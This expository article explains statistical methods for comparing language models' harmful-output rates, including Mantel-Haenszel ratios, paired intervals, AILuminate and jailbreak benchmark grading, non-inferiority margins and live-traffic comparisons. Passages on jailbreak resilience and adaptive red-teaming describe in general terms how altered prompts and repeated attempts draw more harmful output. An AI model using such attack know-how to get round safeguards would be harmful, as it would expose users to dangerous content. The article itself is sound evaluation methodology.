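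R_MH = Σ a_k / (r Σ c_k) = (Σ a_k / Σ n1k) / (Σ c_k / Σ n0k)

which is the crude risk ratio. The proof does not assume a common risk ratio, so the equality holds however much the categories differ.

On a complete shared-prompt benchmark, r is 1, so stratifying by hazard, language, prompt length or any other property of the prompts does not change S* against a single reference model. The weights h_k are 500 for every AILuminate hazard, so S* compares the two models on a mix in which each hazard makes up one twelfth of the prompts. MLCommons chose that mix deliberately, but a company whose users ask mainly about health might prefer a different one, which stratifying with Mantel-Haenszel weights would not provide.

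The crude and Mantel-Haenszel ratios can differ if responses are missing. For example, suppose a tested model and a reference model are identical, with harmful-output rates of 20% on 1,000 privacy prompts and 2% on 1,000 weapons prompts, but a technical fault loses half of the tested model's weapons responses. The tested model's overall rate becomes 210 / 1,500, or 14%, against 11% for the reference, so the crude ratio is 1.27, while the Mantel-Haenszel ratio is still 1.00. Keeping only the prompts that both models answered would also give 1.00. Neither method corrects the bias if the missing responses differ from the rest of their category, as they would if a safety filter had blocked the worst ones and the evaluators had recorded each block as an error.

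### Treating each prompt as a category

Stratifying does change the variance. Let A and C be the total numbers of harmful outputs from the model under test and the reference. If each model has n_k responses in category k, the Greenland-Robins variance simplifies to

1/A + 1/C − 2 Σ(a_k c_k / n_k) / (A C)

The subtracted term grows when both models produce their harmful outputs in the same categories. The gain is usually modest with categories as broad as AILuminate's hazards, because prompts within a hazard differ widely. It is largest when each prompt is its own category, with one response from each model. Every prompt then falls into one of four groups, shown here for an invented evaluation with 1,000 prompts.

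| | Reference harmful | Reference not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test harmful | e = 40 | f = 30 | 70 |
| Model under test not harmful | g = 60 | 870 | 930 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The risk ratio is (e + f) / (e + g) = 70 / 100 = 0.70, with or without pairing. For the variance, each prompt has n1k = n0k = 1 and N_k = 2, so its term in the numerator of the Greenland-Robins formula is (m_k − 2 a_k c_k) / 4. If both models were harmful, this is (2 − 2) / 4 = 0. If only one was, it is 1/4, and if neither was, it is 0 again. The numerator therefore adds up to (f + g) / 4. The two sums in the denominator are (e + f) / 2 and (e + g) / 2, and the factors of 4 cancel:

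variance of ln R_MH = (f + g) / [(e + f)(e + g)]

In the example, the variance is 90 / 7,000 = 0.0129, and the 95% interval is 0.56 to 0.87. Treating the 2,000 responses as coming from separate prompts would give a variance of 0.0223 and an interval of 0.52 to 0.94. Without pairing, the evaluators would need about 1.7 times as many prompts for the same precision.

Pairing narrows the interval here because the models failed together on 40 prompts, far more than the roughly 7 (70 × 100 / 1,000) expected if their failures were unrelated. A sample with unusually many hard prompts raises both models' rates, so much of its effect on the ratio cancels. The paired interval would be wider than the unpaired one if two models shared fewer failures than chance predicts, which could happen if the developer had trained the new model specifically on the old one's failures.

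The same formula can also be derived without assuming a common risk ratio. If the n prompts are treated as a random sample of possible prompts, the variance of ln A is approximately 1/A − 1/n, that of ln C is 1/C − 1/n, and their covariance is e/(A C) − 1/n. The variance of ln A − ln C is the sum of the variances minus twice the covariance, which is 1/A + 1/C − 2e/(A C) = (f + g) / (A C). The Greenland-Robins variance can be too small when the risk ratio varies, but this problem therefore does not arise when each model gives one response per prompt.

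When each prompt is a category, the Mantel-Haenszel test also simplifies to McNemar's test, (|f − g| − 1)² / (f + g). The value here is 29² / 90 = 9.3, well above the threshold of 3.84. Prompts on which both models failed do not affect the test, but they count towards the ratio and bring it closer to 1.

Two overall rates are not enough to calculate a paired interval, because they don't show how many failures the models share. With totals of 70 and 100 failures, the models could share anywhere from 0 to 70, and the interval could be as wide as 0.52 to 0.95 or as narrow as 0.62 to 0.80. A developer who cannot publish the prompts could still publish e, f and g. AILuminate's official prompts are confidential, so outsiders depend on MLCommons for these counts. Ghosh and colleagues name the choice of prompts and the randomness of responses as sources of uncertainty, but the error bands around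 their grades cover only the judge's mistakes.

### Repeated responses and related prompts

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so evaluators sometimes collect several responses to each one. Let x_i be the share of the tested model's responses to prompt i that are harmful, and y_i the same share for the reference. With an equal number of responses per prompt, the risk ratio is R = Σ x_i / Σ y_i, and the variance of its logarithm is approximately

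Σ (x_i − R y_i)² / (Σ x_i)²

Each prompt contributes one squared error, however many responses it received. With one response each, the formula reduces to the paired variance above.

Counting every response as independent can make the interval much too narrow. Suppose both models answer each of 100 prompts ten times, and each model's ten responses to a prompt are either all harmful or all harmless. If e = 4, f = 3 and g = 6, the totals are again 70 and 100 harmful outputs in 1,000 responses, and the unpaired formula gives the same 0.52 to 0.94 as before. The prompt-level interval is 0.35 to 1.41, which is no evidence of a difference. The Greenland-Robins formula is still too narrow with each prompt as a category, giving 0.56 to 0.87, because it assumes a common ratio. Here the ratio is 1, zero or infinite on every prompt where at least one model fails.

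Whether the wider interval is right depends on the claim. A claim about only these 100 prompts has no sampling error, since the models' behaviour on them is perfectly regular. But evaluators nearly always want to draw conclusions about other prompts of the same kind, and collecting more responses to the same prompts can't reduce the error from the choice of prompts. If half of the one-response variance comes from the choice of prompts and half from randomness in the responses, collecting ten responses per prompt reduces the variance by 45%, while using ten times as many prompts reduces it by 90% for the same total number of responses.

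Related prompts cause a similar problem. Three suppliers wrote most of AILuminate's prompts, and MLCommons allowed them to generate some as variants of a "seed" prompt, as long as the variants were not essentially the same. If a model fails on one variant, it will probably fail on others, so 1,000 prompts may provide less information than 1,000 independent ones. Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the paired example came from 200 seeds with five variants each. A correlation of 0.25 between the errors x_i − R y_i of variants from the same seed would double the variance, since 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 2. The interval would widen from 0.56–0.87 to 0.51–0.96. With a correlation of 1, it would be 0.43–1.15.

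An evaluator can correct this by adding up the errors within each seed before squaring them. MLCommons could do this, because Ghosh and colleagues required suppliers to submit the template whenever they generated prompts from a seed. Differences between suppliers are harder to handle, because three suppliers are too few to estimate how much results would vary with others. An evaluator can at best report the ratio separately for each supplier's prompts.

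A bootstrap can also produce the interval, without a formula. The analyst draws 1,000 prompts at random with replacement, keeping both models' responses to each prompt together, and recalculates the ratio. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval, which should be close to 0.56 to 0.87 for the paired example. The analyst should draw separately within each hazard to keep the mix of hazards fixed, and where prompts share a seed, should draw all of that seed's prompts together. Drawing individual responses, or drawing separately for the two models, would lose the pairing.

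The bootstrap works poorly when counts are small. If a reference model produced harmful output on 2 of 24 prompts, about 12% of the redrawn datasets would contain neither of those prompts. The ratio is undefined or infinite in those datasets, so a 95% interval has no finite upper limit.

### The Jailbreak Benchmark and the precision of grades

MLCommons' second benchmark measures how well systems' safeguards hold when users try to bypass them. Maple and colleagues chose 264 seed prompts, 24 in each of 11 hazards, so two harmful outputs in 24 prompts is a realistic result for one hazard. They tested eight open-weight systems, each of which answered the original seeds as a baseline and then altered versions of them. Altered prompts from the same seed are related in the same way as variants in AILuminate, so the seed is the natural unit for a confidence interval for either the original or the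 altered prompts.

The benchmark keeps AILuminate's grade bands and adds the Resilience Gap, which is a system's harmful-output rate on the altered prompts minus its rate on the originals. The average rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. A ratio to the reference cannot replace the gap, because if a system and its reference both went from 10% to 20%, S* would be 1 in both conditions even though each had become twice as likely to produce harmful output.

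The baseline rates for all 11 hazards are consistent with one response per seed from each system, or 192 responses per hazard. The lowest rate, 1.56% for violent crimes, corresponds to 3 harmful outputs across the eight systems. At least five systems therefore had none, and if one of those was the reference, S* would be undefined for that hazard. If the reference instead had one harmful output, a system would be Excellent with none, Good with one, Fair with two and Poor with three, so no system could be Very Good.

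With slightly larger counts the grade is still nearly uninformative. If the model under test is harmful on 4 of 24 prompts and the reference on 2, the ratio is 2, which is graded Fair. The variance of the logarithm is 1/4 − 1/24 + 1/2 − 1/24 = 0.667, and the unpaired 95% interval is 0.40 to 9.9, which touches every relative band from Very Good to Poor. Pairing narrows the interval somewhat. If those 4 prompts include the 2 on which the reference was harmful, the paired interval is 0.75 to 5.3, which still spans Good, Fair and Poor. The formulas are also rough with so few events. At these rates, evaluators would need about 740 prompts per hazard for an unpaired interval around 2 to fit inside the Fair band.

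An Excellent rating on 24 prompts is even weaker evidence. It requires no harmful outputs, but a system with a true harmful-output rate of 12% would achieve that about 5% of the time.

The table shows how precise S* is for different numbers of prompts and harmful-output rates. It gives the unpaired 95% interval around an observed ratio of 1 when both models have the stated rate.

| Prompts | Both at 10% | Both at 5% | Both at 1% |
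|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (one Jailbreak hazard) | 0.18–5.5 | too few events | too few events |
| 264 (all Jailbreak seeds) | 0.60–1.67 | 0.48–2.10 | 0.18–5.5 |
| 1,000 (one AILuminate hazard) | 0.77–1.30 | 0.68–1.47 | 0.42–2.39 |
| 12,000 (all AILuminate hazards) | 0.93–1.08 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.78–1.29 |

Sampling error in the overall AILuminate grade is small enough to tell most bands apart. The hazard grades are precise enough when the reference fails on at least 5% of prompts, but at 1% the interval runs from Very Good to Fair. As models become safer, these grades will get noisier unless MLCommons adds prompts or makes them harder. More prompts don't help a system whose true ratio lies on a boundary. If its true S* is 1.5, for example, it will be graded Good about half the time and Fair the other half. Publishing S* with its interval would avoid giving such a system an arbitrary label.

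Maple and colleagues recognise that the 24-seed baseline is the smallest sample in their procedure and the easiest to enlarge. They also caution that the seeds are not a random sample of each hazard, because they were selected partly by screening how several systems responded and then by human review. Neither pairing nor a bootstrap can correct for this selection, so the intervals describe results for other seeds selected in the same way.

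### A reference made from two systems

Ghosh and colleagues build AILuminate's reference from the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. The reference score for each hazard is the worse of the two systems' scores on that hazard, and the overall reference score is the worse of their overall scores. They do this to guarantee that at least two accessible systems earn a Good or better.

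This rule can produce grades that look contradictory. Suppose there are two hazards with equal numbers of prompts.

| | Hazard 1 | Hazard 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference system A | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Reference system B | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Reference score | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| Model under test | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| S* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Grade | Very Good | Very Good | Good |

The model is Very Good in each hazard but only Good overall. At 9% in both hazards, it would be Good in each (0.90) and Fair overall (1.50). The discrepancy always runs in this direction because the overall reference score is the worse of two averages, which can't exceed the average of the worse scores. The overall S* is therefore at least as high as a properly weighted average of the hazard ratios.

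The crude and pooled ratios are therefore equal for AILuminate only when one system supplies the reference score for every hazard. If an analyst pooled the hazard-level reference scores in the table as though they came from a single model, the Mantel-Haenszel ratio would be 0.50 instead of the published 0.83. Both figures are calculated correctly, but the overall S* compares the tested model with a real system, while 0.50 compares it with a hypothetical one that has the weaknesses of both A and B.

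Using the worse of two measured scores as the reference also inflates the reference by chance. If both systems have a true rate of 5% and fail independently, the higher of their observed rates on 1,000 prompts averages about 5.4%, so a third system that was equally safe would get a ratio of about 0.93. The effect is smaller when the two systems fail on the same prompts. An analyst can account for it in a bootstrap by picking the worse system again in each resampled dataset.

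Maple and colleagues use a simpler rule. They compare every system, under both conditions, with one fixed reference system, the second-best accessible system at baseline. On the overall baseline, this gives the same reference score as the AILuminate rule, because the second-best system is the worse of the best two. Within hazards, the two rules can give different reference scores. With a single reference, the overall S* is the Mantel-Haenszel ratio over hazards, and the overall and hazard grades are consistent with each other.

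Either kind of reference limits what a reader can learn from a change of grade. Gemma 2 9B was graded Very Good in English but Good in the French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, while Mistral Large with output moderation rose from Good to Very Good. If the reference score comes from each language's own results, as the rule implies, Gemma could have dropped a grade without producing more harmful output in French. Ghosh and colleagues also expect the reference to improve over time, which would raise the standard. Two systems graded a year apart may therefore have been graded against different references, and deciding which is safer would require their harmful-output rates on the same prompts.

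### Showing that a model is no worse than its reference

Before releasing a model, a developer may only need to know that it is no worse than its predecessor. A non-significant difference does not show this. If both models are harmful on 10 of 1,000 prompts, the ratio is 1 and the difference is not significant, but the confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 2.39, so the new model could be more than twice as likely to produce harm. Smaller tests are less likely to find a significant difference, so a developer who relied on a non-significant result would benefit from testing less.

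Medical statisticians handle this with a non-inferiority test. Before the evaluation, the developer sets a margin M, the largest acceptable ratio. The new model passes if the upper end of the 95% interval is below M. If the true ratio were exactly M, the model would wrongly pass about 2.5% of the time. In the paired example, the upper limit of 0.87 is below 1, so the new model passes with any margin of 1 or more and is better than its reference. The model with 10 harmful outputs in 1,000 would fail with a margin of 1.5, even though it did exactly as well as its reference.

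A strict margin M requires a lot of data. If the two models are equally safe and harm is rare, an 80% chance of passing requires roughly 15.7 / (ln M)² harmful outputs from each model. Pairing reduces this number in proportion to the share of failures the models have in common.

| Margin M | Harmful outputs per model, unpaired | If half the failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 95 | 48 |
| 1.25 | 315 | 158 |
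| 1.1 | 1,730 | 864 |

At a harmful-output rate of 1%, AILuminate's 12,000 prompts would produce about 120 harmful outputs per model. That is enough for a margin of 1.5, but too few for a margin of 1.25 even if the models share half their failures. A margin of 1.1 would require at least 86,000 prompts.

Choosing the margin requires a judgement about acceptable harm that can't be made by statistics alone. MLCommons designed AILuminate's bands to describe systems, not to license an increase, so the Good band's upper limit of 1.5 isn't in itself a reason to set the margin there. A ratio of 1.5 also adds only 0.5 percentage points to a rate of 1% but 10 points to a rate of 20%, so a developer may want to limit the risk difference as well. A pooled ratio can pass even when one category gets much worse. Requiring every hazard to pass would prevent this but would require far more prompts, since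 each hazard alone would need the numbers in the table.

Margins can also accumulate. If each release may be up to 1.25 times as harmful as the one before, the fifth release after the original could be 1.25⁵ = 3.05 times as harmful as the original, which would be graded Poor on the AILuminate scale. Comparing every release with the same reference, on the same prompts, prevents this drift. However, developers may tune later models to prompts they have used for years, so they would occasionally need fresh prompts and would have to test the reference on those too.

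### The "safe reference model" in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already includes a comparison with a reference model. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out when a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

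A model can serve as a reference for a particular risk only if it was on the market before the Code's publication, or if it went through the full risk assessment, its risks were found acceptable, and a report was sent to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

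The new model then has to meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm. The model's scores on benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities must all be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". And there must be no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially.

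A low S* would not satisfy these conditions. The Code's benchmarks measure what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, rather than how often it produces harmful output when asked. A more capable model that refuses more often could have half the harmful-output rate of its reference model and still fail the capability condition. Comparing harmful-output rates could count as evidence on the third condition, because it bears on the model's tendencies and safeguards, but the Code does not prescribe such a comparison.

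The reasoning is nevertheless close to a non-inferiority test. Under the Code, developers should allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", so uncertainty should count against the new model. The Code specifies neither the size of the margin nor a confidence level. It also requires that the new model's scores *all* be no higher than the reference's, which is hard to satisfy. If a developer ran ten benchmarks with independent errors on two equally capable models, the new one would score no higher on every benchmark only about once in a thousand times. The developer must therefore rely on the "negligible" margin of error or on a further clause that disregards minor increases in capability with no material effect on risk, and the width of these allowances largely determines which models qualify.

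A model that qualifies for a risk is exempt from independent external evaluation of that risk, and its developer need not give outside evaluators free access to it for monitoring after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer is also exempt from the requirement to update its report at least every six months. In return, the developer must justify in its report to the AI Office the claim that the model qualifies. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

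The Code does not appear to stop a model accepted in this way from becoming the reference for the next one, if it has completed the rest of the risk assessment. Small permitted increases could then add up over several releases, as they do with a moving non-inferiority margin. Requiring each reference's risks to be acceptable offers some protection, but comparing a new model with the original reference would show the accumulated change directly.

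## Evaluations in which the models answer different prompts

Evaluators can't always give two models the same prompts. The older model may no longer be available, a safety filter may block some of one model's responses, or the only data may come from users, who never send two models the same messages. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio can adjust for the resulting differences in the mix of prompt categories, but whether that is enough depends on how the differences arose.

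### Lost responses

Models given the same prompts can end up being compared on different ones if some of their responses are lost. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of how emotional language affects models' decisions, malformed output and technical errors removed 18.5% of Llama-3.3-70B's responses but none of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Two of the eight models lost significantly different shares of their responses to emotional and neutral prompts, so the losses changed the mix of prompts for those models as well as the number.

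Filters remove responses less randomly than errors do. *BioDisclose* (2026) tests whether models disclose dangerous biomedical information. The provider's filter blocked 93 of the 480 requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, and 103 of the model's responses reached level 2 or higher on the benchmark's disclosure scale. The harmful-output rate is 21.5% if the blocked requests count as harmless and 26.6% if they are left out. If the reference model had no blocked requests, leaving out GPT-5.6 Sol's blocked requests instead of counting them as harmless would raise the risk ratio by 24%.

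The 21.5% is the harmful-output rate of the system that users face, including its filter. The 26.6% is the rate on only the requests that the filter let through, so it does not describe the model without its filter. Without the filter, the rate could be anywhere from 21.5%, if none of the blocked requests would have produced harmful output, to 40.8%, if all of them would have. Stratifying by category does little to narrow this range, because a working filter will block the most dangerous requests in every category.

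Evaluators can instead keep only the prompts that every model answered. *Scam2Prompt* (2025), which examines whether models direct users to malicious websites, compared seven models on 1,377 prompts and then on the 637 that all seven had completed. The smaller set ensures that the models are compared on the same prompts, but it excludes more than half of the original set, including every prompt that at least one model's filter blocked.

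### Red-teamers who adapt to the model

Red-teamers are people or programs that search for prompts that make a model misbehave. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that some attack methods use the model under attack to construct their prompts. Two models attacked by the same method on the same subjects will then receive different prompts, each tailored to the weaknesses of the model that receives it.

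Such a comparison can still be meaningful if it measures how often each model produces harmful output under the same amount of attack effort. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published comparisons of attack methods often violate this requirement. One study reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for a rival. It counted its own attack as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, but generated only one response per prompt for the rival. A prompt with a 1% chance of producing harmful output on each attempt has a 98% chance of doing so at least once in 392 attempts.

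If red-teamers try longer on one model, the extra attempts inflate its harmful-output rate and distort the comparison. An earlier study reported that Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 31% of 160 harmful prompts when asked once. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each prompt at a very high randomness setting, counted a prompt if any response complied, and got 83%, although they used a different judge. Extra attempts raise the rate in every category, so pooling over categories does not correct for them. Evaluators need to use the same list of harmful goals, attack method and number of attempts for both models. They can then define the categories by the original goals, which don't depend on either model.

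### Live traffic before and after a release

Developers can also compare how often two models produce harmful output in real use. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesired responses by 65% both in challenging mental health conversations and in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance on the chatbot. These reductions correspond to risk ratios of 0.35 and about 0.20.

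OpenAI does not say that it held the mix of conversations fixed, and it gives no counts that readers could use to adjust for a change. Reporting the three areas separately keeps shifts between them from distorting the figures, but the conversations within an area could have become more or less serious between August and October. OpenAI had also begun re-routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which changes what each model receives. It attributes the improvement on self-harm to both the new model and additional safeguards.

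In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the same two versions of GPT-5 answer fixed sets of test conversations, so both get the same mix of prompts.

| Area | Risk ratio in live traffic | Unsafe responses in fixed tests, before and after | Risk ratio in fixed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.35 | 72.7%, 7.4% | 0.10 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.20 | 49.3%, 2.4% | 0.05 |
| Self-harm: intent | 0.35 for all self-harm | 12.6%, 6.7% | 0.53 |
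| Self-harm: instructions | 0.35 for all self-harm | 19.5%, 11.0% | 0.56 |

Neither column isolates the effect of the update. OpenAI built the fixed tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, which probably exaggerates the improvement on mental health and emotional reliance. For self-harm, the live improvement is larger. This could be due to the extra safeguards, a change in the conversations, or a difference in what is counted. The live figures include any response that falls short of OpenAI's guidelines, while the test figures include only disallowed content.

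Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI later developed a way to separate differences between models from differences in traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. Both models then respond to the same conversations, which matches their prompts more closely than any set of categories could.

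The method also shows how much traffic alone can affect the results. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's deployment. The model and the simulated environment were the same, but the rate of a given kind of misbehaviour differed between the two sets of conversations by a factor of up to about 2.5. Some of that difference is random error, since many of these behaviours occur only a few times per 100,000 responses. They also found that the rate for a typical category of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI had changed system prompts and other settings over that period. A modest change in the rate observed in deployment after a release is therefore weak evidence about the new model.

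Live and simulated rates can move in opposite directions. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, the live rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 responses, while the simulation had predicted a fall from 56.2 to 37.8. Either users' requests had changed or the simulation had reproduced real conditions poorly. Poor reproduction is a plausible explanation because it caused most of the largest errors in the forecasts for GPT-5.4.

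### Gpt-4 and gpt-5.1 on separate prompts

In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Microsoft researchers Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) explicitly adjusted for a difference in prompts. They used 1,250 prompts that annotators had written about hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The annotators rated the severity of each prompt as safe, low, medium or high. Each prompt went to only one model, 289 to gpt-4 and 961 to gpt-5.1. Annotators then labelled the responses and found 141 (11.3%) harmful.

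Hu and colleagues standardised each model's rate for prompt severity by averaging its rates over one shared mix of severity levels. The standardised rates were 11.79% for gpt-4 and 11.24% for gpt-5.1, a difference of 0.56 percentage points before rounding (95% interval −3.73 to 5.14). The risk ratio for gpt-5.1 against gpt-4 is 0.95. Treating the standardised rates as ordinary ones gives a rough interval of 0.66 to 1.37 for this ratio, so gpt-5.1 could be about a third less likely to produce harmful output than gpt-4 or about a third more likely.

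The paper is inconsistent about how prompts were assigned to the models, which affects what the standardisation achieved. An appendix describes each prompt as "randomly assigned" to one of the models, but the main text warns that the data do not support an "unadjusted model comparison" because the prompts were not matched. If the assignment was random, the crude comparison was already fair and the warning is mistaken. Random assignment with equal probabilities would almost never split 1,250 prompts 289 to 961, but a random procedure that favoured gpt-5.1 by about three to one could have.

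With random assignment, the reason to stratify is to improve precision, and stratifying by severity would have improved it very little. The models produced harmful output on 32 of the 396 safe prompts (8.1%) and on 109 of the 854 others (12.8%). That difference accounts for only about half a percent of the variance in the outcomes.

If the assignment was not random, stratifying has to remove bias, and severity may be the wrong variable to stratify by. If half of gpt-4's prompts and three quarters of gpt-5.1's had been harmful, the harmful-output rates of two identical models would differ by only about 11%, given the rates above. The subject of the prompt matters more. At least 47 of the 189 prompts with sexual content led to harmful responses (25%), compared with at most 94 of the other 1,061 (9%). If a quarter of gpt-4's prompts and an eighth of gpt-5.1's had been sexual, gpt-4 would appear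 about 18% more harmful than an identical model. Standardising for severity would not necessarily correct this difference.

A Mantel-Haenszel ratio over the four severity levels would need sixteen counts: the number of responses and the number of harmful responses from each model at each level. Hu and colleagues give the total number of prompts at each level (396 safe, 236 low, 274 medium and 344 high) but do not split them by model. Even without the outcomes, that split would help check whether the prompts were assigned at random. If they were, gpt-4 should have received about 92, 55, 63 and 80 prompts at the four levels, with a standard deviation of 6 or 7 each. Numbers far from these would be evidence against random assignment.

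The paper's second dataset avoids these problems. Six models answered the same 600 public prompts, and a GPT-5 grader labelled both prompts and responses. The table compares gpt-oss-120b with gpt-5, using counts reconstructed from the published percentages.

| Prompts | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-5 | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (285) | 21 = 7.4% | 40 = 14.0% | 0.53 |
| Safe (315) | 27 = 8.6% | 26 = 8.3% | 1.04 |
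| All (600) | 48 = 8.0% | 66 = 11.0% | 0.73 |

Both models answered every prompt, so the crude and Mantel-Haenszel ratios are both 0.73, and the assignment of prompts does not affect the comparison. The lower overall rate of gpt-oss-120b comes entirely from the harmful prompts, where the risk ratio is 0.53, compared with 1.04 on the other prompts. The difference between these two ratios falls just short of statistical significance if the responses are treated as independent (Q is 3.4, and the threshold is 3.84).

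### Comparable prompts within each category

When the models answer different prompts, a pooled ratio is valid only if the prompts within each category are comparable, both models were tested in every category the conclusion covers, and the evaluators assigned categories based on the prompts, not the responses.

Comparability is the hardest of these to check. Suppose that two identical models produce harmful output on 20% of severe weapons prompts and 2% of mild ones. If 70% of one model's weapons prompts are severe and 30% of the other's are, their rates are

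0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 2% = 14.6%

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%

The risk ratio within a single category is 1.97, although the models don't differ at all. With 1,000 prompts per model, the 95% interval is 1.51 to 2.57. Pooling this category with others that have the same fault would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

Differences this large occur within real categories. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* sorted prompts about suicide by risk. Through consumer apps, chatbots directly answered 48.4% of the high-risk prompts but 4.6% of the very-high-risk ones. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts filed in another dataset under political activities prohibited by OpenAI, and judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven and would clearly be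 permitted for two.

An evaluator who can't measure severity can at least calculate how much it might matter. Let r be the ratio of the severe rate to the mild rate, and let s_1 and s_0 be the shares of severe prompts given to the model under test and the reference. If r is the same for both models, the category's risk ratio is too high by a factor of

[1 + (r − 1) s_1] / [1 + (r − 1) s_0]

In the example, r is 10 and the factor is 7.3 / 3.7 = 1.97. If severe prompts were only twice as likely as the others to draw harmful output, the factor would be 1.31. The formula can also be applied to OpenAI's live figures. If the most serious conversations were ten times as likely to go wrong as the rest, their share would have had to fall from 70% to 17% to produce a 65% reduction with no change in the model. It would be surprising for users' behaviour to change that much in a few weeks, but a smaller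 shift could account for part of the reduction.

### Categories missing from one model's prompts

A category in which only one model received prompts adds nothing to the pooled ratio, so the ratio may cover much less than the evaluation did. This is likely when an evaluator compares one model's benchmark results with another's results in live use. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) drew 200 harmful prompts from two sources, the SORRY-Bench benchmark and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations. Hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation made up 46 of the 68 prompts from real conversations but only 28 of the 132 from the benchmark. The real conversations supplied no prompts for 5 of the 14 categories, including indiscriminate weapons and elections.

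If one model had answered only the benchmark prompts and another only the real ones, 50 of the 132 benchmark prompts would drop out of the Mantel-Haenszel ratio. Hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation would receive 54% of the weight h_k. An evaluator could still report the ratio for the nine shared categories, but that ratio would provide no evidence about weapons.

### Categories assigned from the prompt

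Some datasets attach categories to responses. *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a large dataset for safety training, assigns its 19 harm categories and three severity levels to question-answer pairs. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) calculates rates by the hazard category that a classifier predicts from the response. Such labels help describe what a model got wrong, but stratifying by them can hide the difference that the evaluation is supposed to measure.

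Suppose two models each receive 1,000 comparable weapons prompts. The model under test refuses 900 and gives harmful answers to 40 of the remaining 100. The reference model refuses 500 and gives harmful answers to 200 of the remaining 500. The harmful-output rates are 4% and 20%, a risk ratio of 0.20. If an analyst stratifies by whether the model refused, the refusals contribute nothing to the Mantel-Haenszel ratio, and the harmful-output rate among the other responses is 40% for both models, so the ratio is 1.00. The model under test has a lower overall rate only because it refuses more often, and stratifying by refusal removes that difference from the comparison.

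Removing refusals before scoring has the same effect. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes this as a common step in bias audits, where it prevents auditors from detecting that a model refuses some groups of people more often than others. In a comparison of harmful-output rates, refusals should stay in the denominator as harmless responses.

### The cost of finer categories

Dividing a category further can correct for uneven prompts within it. In the weapons example with identical models, splitting the prompts into severe and mild lowers the ratio from 1.97 to 1.00, with an interval of 0.77 to 1.30. The interval is no wider on the log scale than before, so the correction sacrifices almost no precision.

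If evaluators divide prompts into too many categories, some categories will have too few prompts to compare the models. The sum of the weights h_k is a rough measure of how much information a comparison retains. If evaluators assign N prompts to the models at random and sort them into K categories, the sum falls by a fraction of about K/N. Dividing Hu and colleagues' 1,250 prompts into 16 categories, four subjects by four severities, would reduce the sum by about 1%. With 250 categories it would fall by 20%, and with 625 it would fall by 50%, because half of the comparisons would be lost when a category contained prompts for only one model.

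Splitting by category reduces the sum more when the models' prompt mixes differ, which is when the adjustment is most needed. In the original privacy and weapons example, the sum is 500 without categories and 320 with them, a loss of 36%. This loss is unavoidable because the 800 privacy responses from the model under test have only 200 from the reference to compare with. If nearly all of one model's prompts are severe and nearly all of the other's are mild, fine categories will show that the data can't support a comparison, which is better than producing a precise but wrong ratio.

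Finer categories also help only if evaluators sort the prompts accurately. If they mislabelled 10% of the severe prompts in the weapons example as mild and 10% of the mild ones as severe, the pooled ratio would be 1.30 instead of 1.00. Automated sorting can easily be this inaccurate. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 label their prompts, it found 92% of the cases humans had marked as harmful in a given category, but humans considered 18% of the cases it flagged to be safe.

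### Use of the method in safety evaluation

No safety evaluation published by early December 2026 appears to report a Mantel-Haenszel risk ratio. One reason may be that most public benchmarks give every model the same prompts, which makes the Mantel-Haenszel ratio equal to the crude one. The two ratios can differ when models answer different prompts, as in live traffic, but developers seldom publish the counts by category that outsiders would need to calculate the Mantel-Haenszel ratio.

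Two recent papers use related methods. *FlowPRO* (2026), a paper on training robots, pools results over eight combinations of task and starting model with the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test and the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio. Each method had 100 attempts in every combination, so a pooled risk ratio would have equalled the crude one. *Who is feared and who is protected?*, an audit of how generative AI portrays migrants, uses exact tests stratified by language and scenario. The paper notes that because its design is balanced, differences in the mix of languages and scenarios cannot produce the overall contrast.

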